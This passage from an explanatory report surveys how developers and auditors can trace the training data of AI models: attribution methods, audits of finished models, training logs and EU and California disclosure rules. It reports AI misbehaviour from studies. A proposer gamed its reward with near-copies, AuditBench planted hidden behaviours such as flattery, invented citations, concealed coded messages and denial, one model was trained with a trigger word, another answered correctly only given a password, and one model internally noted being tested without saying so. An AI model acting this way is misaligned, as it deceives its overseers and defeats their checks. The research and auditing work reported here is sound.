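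The study also shows that the more plausible-looking explanation can be the weaker one. Removing the tasks picked by a simpler method, TracIn, had less effect than removing those picked by the influence function. Yet TracIn's list of influential tasks had a higher proportion of shortcut tasks, which made it seem like the better explanation for a model that relies on shortcuts.

### When later tasks depend on earlier ones

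All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged, which isn't true of a self-play curriculum. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions that are the same for a fixed dataset. One, called replay, keeps all the later data as it was and calculates how the final model would differ. The other lets the altered model collect new data from that point on. For small changes, the two are related by

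full effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in probability of c) × F(c)

where c is a possible sequence of later data and F(c) measures the final model that results from it.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model's curriculum could go one of two ways after an early task about graphs. If the model then practises mostly on graphs, it will score 60 on some benchmark, and if it practises mostly on text strings, it will score 50. Training on the early task raises the chance of the graph path from 50% to 60%, which raises the expected score by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. With the later tasks held fixed, though, the early task lowers the final score by 0.4 points. The task would therefore look harmful in a replay, even though its full effect is an average gain of 0.6 points.

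Rege proves that the sign can flip like this even when a learner only chooses between two options over two rounds. More replay doesn't solve the problem. Rege also proves that, in general, knowing how the altered model would respond to every possible sequence of later data is still not enough, because it doesn't show which sequence the model would have received.

However, logs of ordinary runs contain enough information in principle if the learner affects its later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. Rege doesn't discuss self-play curricula, but they seem to fit this description fairly well. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model samples the tasks and attempts with known probabilities, and the rest is fixed software.

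The calculation would be impractical for a long run. It weights each logged run by the ratio of its probability under the altered model to its probability under the original, and that ratio is a product over every later task. If removing one task randomly changed the probability of each later task by about 1%, the combined ratio over 96,000 tasks would typically be about 20 or about 1/20. The weights would be so uneven that 15,000 logged runs would provide about as much information as one unweighted run, and a developer normally has only one logged run.

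Effects are easier to trace over shorter horizons. Rege shows that when the learning rate is small and the learner keeps exploring both options, the gap between replay and the full effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. Developers can also let the curriculum adapt for a few steps after the change and ignore any later adaptation. They would then learn how a task affected the model soon afterwards, which is often what they need if they save versions frequently and notice a fault early.

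### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Most practical attribution work in reinforcement learning traces behaviour only to recent training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) relates a model's behaviour to the most recent batch of experience and a saved version of the model from around the same point in training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution in language-model post-training to filter out attempts whose final answer earned a reward but whose reasoning may be spurious.

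A harder test is whether attribution can find a known cause. To create one, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, first gave a small Qwen model ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some attempts that contained "QZXBT" earned a bonus. In an earlier version of this set-up, retraining without the boosted attempts cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts made no difference, which shows that the boosted attempts were a cause.

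The attribution methods picked out boosted attempts at more than four times the rate of chance. But so did a ranking by gradient size, which used no information about "QZXBT" and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. In this kind of training, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the attempts at it earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with boosted attempts also had larger updates. The methods were picking out the steps where the model learned a lot, which is much less useful than finding what taught it to say "QZXBT".

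Nautiyal then tried to tell individual attempts apart. The training logs held only hashes, short codes that can be used to check whether a text matches the original but not to reproduce it, so this test used fresh attempts from a saved model. The results changed from run to run, and even between two sets of attempts from the same saved model. Single tokens were more promising. In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens pointed partly in the expected direction, but this signal gets lost in the gradient for a whole response.

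The model was small and the habit artificial, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But a planted habit with a concentrated cause should be easy to trace. Behaviour learned from a self-play curriculum is harder to trace because the prompts change too.

### Scoring tasks as the model writes them

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) uses a simple form of attribution during self-play instead of afterwards. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards its proposer for difficulty, but two equally difficult tasks can teach the solver different things. CompassPlay rewards the proposer for tasks that should push the solver towards a chosen goal.

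The developers choose a reference set that represents the goal, in this case 32 maths problems with correct solutions. The proposer never sees them. For each new coding task that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, the software calculates the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution, g, and compares it with the average gradient for the reference set, g_ref:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

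This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if learning the task would move the solver in the same direction as learning the maths problems, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. The numerator is roughly the influence function for one small training step, without the Hessian. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops a task from scoring higher just because its gradient is large. Large gradients spoiled Nautiyal's rankings in this way.

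The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and averaged its scores over the last quarter of training:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Proposer rewarded by CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The gain in coding looks reliable, but the gain in mathematics, the subject of the reference set, is less certain because the results of the three CompassPlay runs varied by about as much as the gain. CompassPlay also used about a third more compute, at 95 GPU-hours per run compared with 71.

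In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer exploited the score. The reference was the solver's proof of an earlier theorem, and the proposer could see that theorem. It learned to submit near-copies of it, often with only the names changed, and by round 75 these made up 96% of the eligible tasks. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut their share to below 0.5%. A high score can therefore mean that a task repeats the reference, and someone has to inspect the tasks to find out.

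CompassPlay discards the gradients once it has calculated the rewards. If developers kept the scores, they would have a reason for each task, which an ordinary self-play curriculum lacks. A log could record that the solver got a task right in three of eight attempts and that the gradient from that task pointed slightly towards the maths problems. Developers could then sort thousands of tasks by score and read those with the highest and lowest scores.

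Developers could also look for side effects by adding more reference sets, such as a few dozen dishonest answers. The software already has the gradient for each task, so each extra set would need only one more reference gradient per step and a quick comparison. But they would have to choose the sets in advance.

Keeping a compressed gradient for each task would help developers trace a model's behaviour back to the tasks it trained on. Nautiyal reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers in a way that roughly preserves comparisons between gradients. At 192 proposals per step, a 200-step run produces 38,400 tasks, and their compressed gradients would take up about 10 gigabytes. A developer who discovered dishonesty months later could load the saved versions of the model, calculate the gradient for dishonest answers at each one, and search the whole curriculum for tasks with similar gradients.

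The search would identify tasks that may have contributed to the behaviour, but it wouldn't show that they caused it. Each score describes one small hypothetical step of imitating a correct solution, while the solver actually learned by reinforcement. The score also leaves out any effect on later tasks, and *CompassPlay* doesn't test whether removing high-scoring tasks would make the model worse. Properly checking a task's effect requires rerunning the curriculum without it several times. Maths scores in the difficulty-rewarded runs varied by about one point between repeats, so confirming that a batch of tasks raised the score by half a point would take roughly 37 runs with the batch and 37 without, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

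## What can be recovered from the finished model alone?

Every attribution method needs the training examples, or at least a stored gradient for each one. A developer may have neither, because someone deleted the logs of a self-play run or because the model came from another company. The developer then has only the model itself, and sometimes an earlier version to compare it with.

### Was this text in the training set?

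Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives it. In the basic version, an auditor calculates that probability and flags the text if it is high enough. Better versions compare it with the probability a reference model gives, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, add a second signal by feeding a model's output back to it. The model repeatedly continues a passage, with new words replacing the oldest ones, until none of the original is left. The continuations tend to stay close to the passage for longer if it was in the training data. They measured this drift in 12 ways and combined the results with eight existing tests. They set each test to give false alarms on 1% of unseen texts. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters,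 the existing tests identified between 8.9% and 18.4% of the training texts, and the combined versions identified between 20.8% and 24.7%.

That is a clear improvement, but an auditor would still miss three quarters of the training texts. If one candidate in 100 was in the training data, about four out of five flagged texts would be false alarms. The test was also fairly easy, because it left out unseen texts that shared many short sequences with the training set.

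Machine-written data is full of such near-copies. A generator that wrote the question about Beth's cookies has probably also written one about Tom's muffins. A model trained on Tom's question will also predict Beth's easily, so a test that responds to close matches will flag Beth's question even if it was never in the data. A test that responds only to exact wording avoids this mistake, but the auditor then needs the original text, and running the generator again will produce something different.

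Łapacz and Pawlak's signal seems to be mostly of the exact kind. When they averaged one existing test over slightly altered copies of each text, its detection rate fell from 18.4% to 10.2%. Self-generated text should be harder still, since the model already gave its own output a fairly high probability before training on it. (They didn't test this, so it is only a prediction.)

Machine-written text can also look like training data when it isn't. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on paraphrases of real conversations between patients and doctors. They then ran a standard membership test on the original conversations and on ChatGPT-written ones that had played no part in the training. A lower score is supposed to mean that a text was in the training data. The real conversations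 averaged 0.411 and ChatGPT's 0.115, so the test identified the wrong dataset. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of ChatGPT's text.

### Matching a whole dataset

Their own method compares collections of text. The auditor needs a sample of the suspected dataset but only ordinary access to the model. Software starts with blank or neutral prompts, so as not to put words into the model's mouth, and then turns altered versions of the replies into new prompts. Once it has about 2,000 replies, it compares them with the sample in both meaning and choice of words. Each word w gets a relevance score

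r(w) = √f(w) · log(f(w)/g(w))

where f is its frequency in the collection and g its frequency in general language. A word that makes up 1% of the collection and 0.01% of general language scores 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. A word that is just as overrepresented but 10,000 times rarer scores only 0.0046, which stops a few oddities from deciding the result.

The method identified the right source 95.6% of the time and wrongly flagged a model 4.4% of the time. These figures are averages from three pairs of datasets, over the range of thresholds where the method worked best, so results on new data will probably be somewhat worse.

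In one experiment, a student model learned from a teacher trained on real medical conversations, but the student's training text came from ChatGPT. The student's replies still matched the real conversations (0.62 to 0.74, where anything above 0.5 counts as a match) and not ChatGPT's (0.43 to 0.46). Matching can therefore help trace information back through a generator, but a match doesn't prove that the model itself was trained on the dataset.

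An auditor with access to the weights can look for a dataset's accidental associations between words and labels. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. It compares the associations inside the classifier being audited with those inside another classifier trained only on the suspected dataset. On average, this method did better than the existing tests it was compared with. But here too, the auditor must already have the dataset.

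### Was any of the data machine-written?

In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask the broader question of whether a model learned from machine-written text at all, which doesn't require a suspected source. Their simplest test works on classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam. The auditor trains 20 reference classifiers, ten on human text only and ten with machine-written text included, and gives them 200 machine-written examples. The classifiers trained with machine-written text tend to be more confident about these examples. The auditor finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups and uses it as the threshold for judging the unknown classifier.

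This gave the right answer 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference classifiers cost less than $2 to train. Querying with human-written text worked well when the training data had been entirely machine-written (93.2%) but poorly when it was a mixture (67.5%). An auditor with access to the weights and 100 reference classifiers could reach 94.4%.

The classifiers were small, and Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude large language models. Extending the test to them would mean training 20 reference models of that size, which would be very expensive. Half of those would need data free of machine-written text, which is hard to guarantee for web data. The result would also be of little use for a model like Olmo 3, which is already known to have trained on machine-written text. A developer would want to know which generator wrote that text and from what material.

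### Tracing generated text to its source

Sometimes the generated data survives without the model that produced it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much such data reveals about the real text the generator was trained on. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on film reviews or news articles to which they had added extra passages, called canaries, 12 times each. The model then generated a synthetic dataset of about the same size. An attacker who saw only this dataset had to work out which canaries the generator had trained on.

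The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and checked whether those counts made a canary more likely. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.91 or more for an attacker with access to the generator. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the generator.

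The traces are far too faint for a reader to notice. In one test, about 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic data when the generator had trained on it, and 28.0 when it hadn't. Strange canaries left fainter traces than ordinary ones, because the generator memorised them but was unlikely to write anything similar. So rewriting private documents with a model doesn't make them safe to publish. But this is a weak way to recover lost origins, because the attacker already had each candidate passage and four reference models trained on nearly the same data.

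### Asking the model what changed

A developer can find out what a model learned without having a candidate text to test. If an earlier version exists, the developer can subtract its weights from the finished model's. The difference contains everything that training changed, but as billions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to put the change into words:

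1. They fine-tune 4,660 copies of a model. Each copy learns to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message begins with a secret code.
2. They train one adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any of these copies will correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" when the adapter is attached.
3. They attach it to a copy it has never been used with and ask the same question.

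The auditor didn't need the code to get the answers, which averaged 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic on 100 new copies of a small Qwen model. Asking the copies directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

A second adapter did nearly as well on news. A generator had expanded one headline into 100 stories, none of which contained the headline, and a copy of the model had trained on them. The adapter's attempts to recover the headline scored 4.22. When Goel and colleagues swapped the two adapters, the scores fell to 1.22 and 1.25, hardly better than with no adapter. Another version, trained to report the secret code, failed on all 100 copies of each of the five models they tried.

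An adapter therefore seems to recognise only the kind of change it was trained on. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the training to models with a range of behaviours, including some that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. But *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this direct form of training needs a correct description of how each example model has changed. No one can write that description for a side effect they haven't discovered. A long self-play run would also change many behaviours at once, whereas each of Goel and colleagues' copies had only one thing to report.

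### Searching for hidden behaviours

The other approach is to question the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works, using 56 models built for the purpose. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. In one behaviour especially relevant to machine-written data, the model hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is writing training data.

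Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. All of them then had further training not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Some additional tools helped and others did harm:

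| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

(For the three successful tools, another model supplied a varied set of prompts. Without that help they did no better than chat.)

Two of these tools partly recover the content of the missing data. The first is to have the model continue raw text. A model trained on documents about itself may then write similar documents. The second is to have the model write the user's messages. This helped in a case where the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour, but the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed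 this up and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

The honesty vector did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Results also depended heavily on how the model learned its behaviour. For models that learned from example conversations and then had the stricter training against confessing, the average across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

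These rates could be too high or too low for side effects that nobody planned. Researchers deliberately trained a single behaviour into each AuditBench model, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Allowing ten guesses also makes the rates look better than they would be in practice, because a developer has no answer key and would have to investigate all ten. The rates could be too low because most accidental habits don't come with training to conceal them. Tülu 3, for example, would deny to anyone who asked that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, though it is hard to think of asking.

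### Reading the model's internal activity

In principle, a full account of how a model works would reveal everything it had learned. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards one, but this proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was concentrating instead on work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

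Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Agents that used the descriptions were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data.

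However, this training directly rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not for being true. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also describe what the model represents while it processes a particular text, so they may not reveal a side effect if no one supplies a text that brings it out.

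### Why purpose is lost

Suppose two developers train the same model on the same negotiation exercises, with the same settings and random choices. One wants it to bargain well, and the other wants it to recognise dishonest bargaining. They will end up with identical models, so nobody can tell from the weights which aim a developer had.

The origin of training data is easier to recover than its purpose, because people and generators usually write differently and some of the difference reaches the model. Purpose leaves a trace only to the extent that it shapes the text. Goel and colleagues' second adapter could recover a headline because 100 stories had been built around it, but it couldn't have revealed why they chose a dragon boat race in Vancouver.

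Guessing the purpose of training from its effects can be badly misleading. An auditor who found dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 might have concluded that someone had trained it to deceive, when Anthropic had been teaching it business skills.

A self-play curriculum leaves even less to infer from. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the reward for proposing a task depends on how often the solver failed it at that step. By the end of training, the solver may get the same task right every time, and nothing in the weights shows that the task was ever difficult.

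## What do internal records and public disclosures preserve?

A log written during training can show how hard a task was when the model learned from it, which the finished model's weights don't show. In a self-play curriculum, the training software already handles nearly everything worth recording in order to calculate rewards, so it only has to save that information.

### A record of one task

One of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's tasks was a small program that replaces each number in a list and adds up the results. A full lineage record for it might look like this, with invented values:

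| Field | Entry | What it helps to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The model as it stood after step 199 | Origin |
| Prompt and seed examples | The proposer's instructions and six past tasks | Origin and part of the purpose |
| Sampling settings | Amount of randomness 1.0, random seed 48213 | Origin |
| Output | The program, its input and the reasoning before them | Content |
| Verifier, filters and judge | Python 3.11, fourth version of the banned-module list, no judge | Content (how far to trust the answer) and purpose |
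| Grades | Three of eight attempts correct, proposer reward 0.625 | Purpose |
| Rejected attempts | The five wrong answers in full | Content and a clue to the effect |
| Training step | 200 | Where to look for the effect |

Rejected attempts also change the model, because reinforcement learning makes those answers less likely, but they are the easiest records to throw away. Discarded tasks are worth keeping because they let a developer check what the filter removes. R-Zero's filter, for example, often removes the questions with the most reliable labels, and a developer who kept only the remaining questions couldn't discover that.

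The grades preserve purpose in a narrow sense. They show that the task scored well because the solver got it right three times in eight, but someone has to record separately why the developers wanted to reward difficulty.

A developer can use the recorded training step to choose which saved versions of the model to compare, and the recorded attempts to see what training encouraged and discouraged. The record doesn't show what the model learned, so finding that out still takes experiments or attribution.

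### What it costs to keep everything

Suppose a developer generates a billion examples of 2,000 tokens each, and stores each token as a 4-byte number. The text takes up

1,000,000,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 8 terabytes,

which fits on one large hard drive. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the attempts add 320 terabytes. That is a lot of drives, but a company that can afford to generate 80 trillion tokens can afford to store them.

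Saving the generators may take more space than saving the tasks they write. In self-play the generator changes at every step, and a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Saving all 500 versions from a run would take 7 terabytes, for at most 96,000 tasks. For a model the size of Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, it would take 400 terabytes. Developers can save only every tenth or fiftieth version, but then, for most tasks, they no longer have the exact version that wrote them.

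Records of how each example affected the model also take more storage than the text. At the 65,536 numbers per example that Nautiyal used, compressed gradients for a billion examples would need about 262 terabytes, roughly 33 times as much as the examples themselves.

A developer can afford to keep all of these records, but not to have people read them all. At six minutes an example, one person could read about 20,000 in a working year, or 0.002% of the billion. So a complete log is mostly useful for looking something up later, once the developer has a reason to look.

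### Why developers can't just run the generator again

With most set-ups, if a developer keeps only the prompts and the generator, some of the regenerated text will differ from the original.

Random sampling can make a generator's output differ from one run to the next, but a recorded seed deals with that. Rounding is harder to control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right, but 0.6 if the computer adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. On a graphics chip, the order can depend on the model of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the generator picks, and everything after that token may change too.

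If a rerun produces a different token once in every 10,000, a 2,000-token example would come out identical about 82% of the time, and a 10,000-token attempt only 37% of the time. A self-play curriculum is much harder to reproduce, because one changed attempt can change a reward, and therefore the update and the model that writes the next tasks. With up to 192 tasks in a step and eight attempts at each, the rerun would probably diverge from the original within the first step.

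Developers can make an exact rerun possible on the same hardware and software by forcing a fixed order of calculation, though this usually slows the run. The training record proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes most of the details they would need: dataset versions, code, libraries, random seeds, chip type and driver version. But it stores some of these, including the seeds, as hashes, which can confirm a seed that someone already has but don't reveal it. Nautiyal's training logs had the same limitation.

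A developer can't regenerate its training text if the generator belongs to another company that has since withdrawn it. Keeping the text is safer, and storing it costs little.

### Logs of decisions

The usual way to document a dataset is a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The dataset's creators answer standard questions, such as why they made it, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that datasheets are snapshots, often compiled by hand. A snapshot suits a dataset like GSM8K, which stopped changing once it was released. But a self-play curriculum changes during training, so a datasheet written beforehand can describe only the rules, and one written afterwards has to describe hundreds of batches at once.

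Ojewale and colleagues instead propose an audit trail, a running log of events. Each entry records the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the model and dataset concerned, and further details. Software adds entries automatically, for example when training starts or ends or when it saves a version of the model.

People also add entries to the log. When a manager approves a dataset or waives a safety requirement, the entry records who did it, why, and under what conditions. The reasons include the part of a developer's purpose that a task's reward leaves out. The two imaginary developers who trained identical models on the same negotiation exercises would have different audit trails if each had recorded its reason honestly.

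To make tampering visible, the software calculates a hash from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate the hash of entry 41. A developer could still edit entry 40 and recalculate every later hash, so outsiders can trust the log only if someone else holds a copy of the original hashes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures or an outside timestamping service to address this problem.

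They also released a small Python logging library that registers a dataset once, with its version, source, number of rows and processing steps. A curriculum that generates new tasks at every step would need a new registration for each step, or a link from each step to a lineage record like the one above. As the paper acknowledges, an audit trail establishes the order of events but doesn't show that one caused another. For example, an entry showing that negotiation training began in March and dishonesty appeared in April would only give developers a good lead to investigate.

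### Proving what a model trained on

A developer's log does not by itself prove what data a model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince someone else that particular data produced a set of weights. One method has the developer commit to a random seed in advance. Another checks saved versions of the model for traces of the data they had just trained on, which a model temporarily fits unusually well.

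*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the developer publishes a commitment to a hash of every example before training, then proves, without revealing the examples, that each training update used them. Self-play doesn't fit this design because its examples don't exist yet when the developer has to commit to them.

A developer could commit to each batch as it appears, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, do something close to that:

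1. At each step, the software records short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the state of the optimiser, and the batch of data.
2. It checks that the weights at the end of one step match those at the start of the next, so nobody can slip in an unrecorded update between them.
3. It repeats a random selection of steps, about 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

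If a developer cheats on k steps and the software checks each step with probability 1%, the chance that it checks none of them is 0.99ᵏ. One false step would escape 99% of the time, 100 would all escape 37% of the time, and 500 would all escape less than 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma found that the system almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model. Earlier methods were much slower or were poor at detecting extra data. The practical version depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program that signs the log.

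Someone with the resulting certificate can check whether a particular text was in the training data, but this check can mislead when the data is machine-written. If a generator has memorised a benchmark question and writes a reworded version of it, the certificate could correctly show that the original question was absent even though the model had trained on something nearly identical. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) warns of this kind of leak, in which a synthetic dataset carries over biases or proprietary content from the generator's own training data.

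The certificate also covers only training, not generation. It could prove that a model trained on a task at step 200, but not which model wrote the task or what prompt that model was given.

### What the EU requires

These tools are mostly proposals and prototypes. What outsiders have in practice is a set of public documents that two laws require.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the training content. They must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

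In the section on synthetic data, a company states whether it used any and whether it was text, images, audio or video. The company names any generators that are on the market and links to their own summaries where those exist. For other generators, such as unreleased internal models, it gives some information, including a general description of the generator's training data if this is known and matters for people's legal rights.

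The European Commission's public disclosure form has no field for prompts, filters, error rates or the amount of synthetic data. The Commission explicitly doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, only the total size of each type of content, within broad ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Developers could therefore report the same range for a model trained on 5% machine-written text and one trained on 60%.

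Companies may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate. Neither the notice nor the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the term. Elsewhere on the form, companies are supposed to indicate whether a model keeps training on "new or dynamic data", which suggests data that continues to arrive or change, and a self-play curriculum could easily count. The size section also concerns the data as it stands before training, when a self-play curriculum doesn't exist yet. A company could use either argument to leave the curriculum out, though I don't know of any company that has.

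It is unclear whether self-generated data belongs in the synthetic-data section. The section's introduction refers to training on "the outputs of another AI model", which, read literally, excludes a model's own tasks and attempts. But the question that follows covers any AI-generated data that the company created to train the model, which would include them. The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. Its examples are modest, such as captions for images, so it is less clear where a company should report several trillion tokens of rewritten web pages like those in Trinity Large's training data.

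### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, a day before releasing the model in the EU. The summary lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of synthetic text, images, video and audio. It says that specialised internal models and other companies' models also produced some of the data, but doesn't name them. Their output was meant to fill gaps where specialised data is scarce, with examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes. OpenAI doesn't disclose what share of the training data was synthetic or what share came from any of the generators.

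There are no links to the generators' summaries either, although at least one existed: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated 29 July. The name "GPT-5.6" is also ambiguous because OpenAI has released several versions under it, including Luna, Sol and Terra.

OpenAI does state in the document that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. If it also started from different initial weights, which seems likely, then subliminal learning from GPT-5.5 should be fairly weak, going by the experiments on Pythia and OLMo models. Subliminal learning from the unnamed internal models could be stronger, because one of them might be an early version of GPT-6 Astra itself, and hidden traits transfer most easily from such a model.

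Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives less detail on this point. The form calls for the names of the models that generated data, but Anthropic lists types: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It also confirms that unreleased Anthropic models wrote some of the data. A reader can't tell whether an earlier Claude or another company's model wrote most of it.

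### What California requires

California's law AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the law's main sponsor wanted it to help consumers compare AI systems and judge how much confidence to place in them. The summary must cover twelve items, including the data's sources, ownership, size, processing and dates, and whether it contains personal information. The twelfth is whether the developer "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation", according to FindLaw's copy of the law.

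The word "continuously" in California's AB 2013 makes it hard to argue that a self-play curriculum doesn't count as synthetic data generation. The law also requires estimated sizes for dynamic datasets, which the EU lets companies omit. But developers don't have to name a generator, and explaining the purpose of synthetic data is optional. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists how a developer generated its synthetic data among the things AB 2013 covers, but the law only requires developers to state whether they generated any.

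OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* fits on one page. Its only disclosure on synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It does not specify which systems, what the data was for, or whether the generation is continuous.

Anthropic's filing is longer and goes through the items one by one. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that both companies still list only general categories, including synthetic data, and identify no specific datasets. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston quotes Anthropic's statement that its models train on datasets of "billions of tokens" and argues that this is too low by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's later EU summary supports him, since it ticks the box for over 10 trillion tokens of text alone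 for Claude Opus 5. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the California filing could underestimate the amount of training data by a factor of thousands.

(Johnston also ran the filing through a detector, which classified all of it as machine-written. He puts the chance that this is right at about 99.99%, based on the detector's low rate of false alarms. That doesn't quite follow, because the figure also depends on how likely a machine-written filing was to begin with. Who wrote it matters less than how little is in it.)

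### Grading the EU summaries

The most thorough outside review of the EU documents is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with Mozilla. It scores each summary on up to 242 points, 28 of which concern synthetic data and other sources. It combines these into one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and another for usefulness (whether people can act on it).

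In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that in January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, one of which wasn't labelled as an EU training data summary. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The best came from small, open projects, and the researchers argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded labs can too.

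More companies published as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) came out on 7 August. By the time of a later, undated count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 models lacked one. The second number went up partly because companies kept releasing models. Some of the grades on that page are:

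| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
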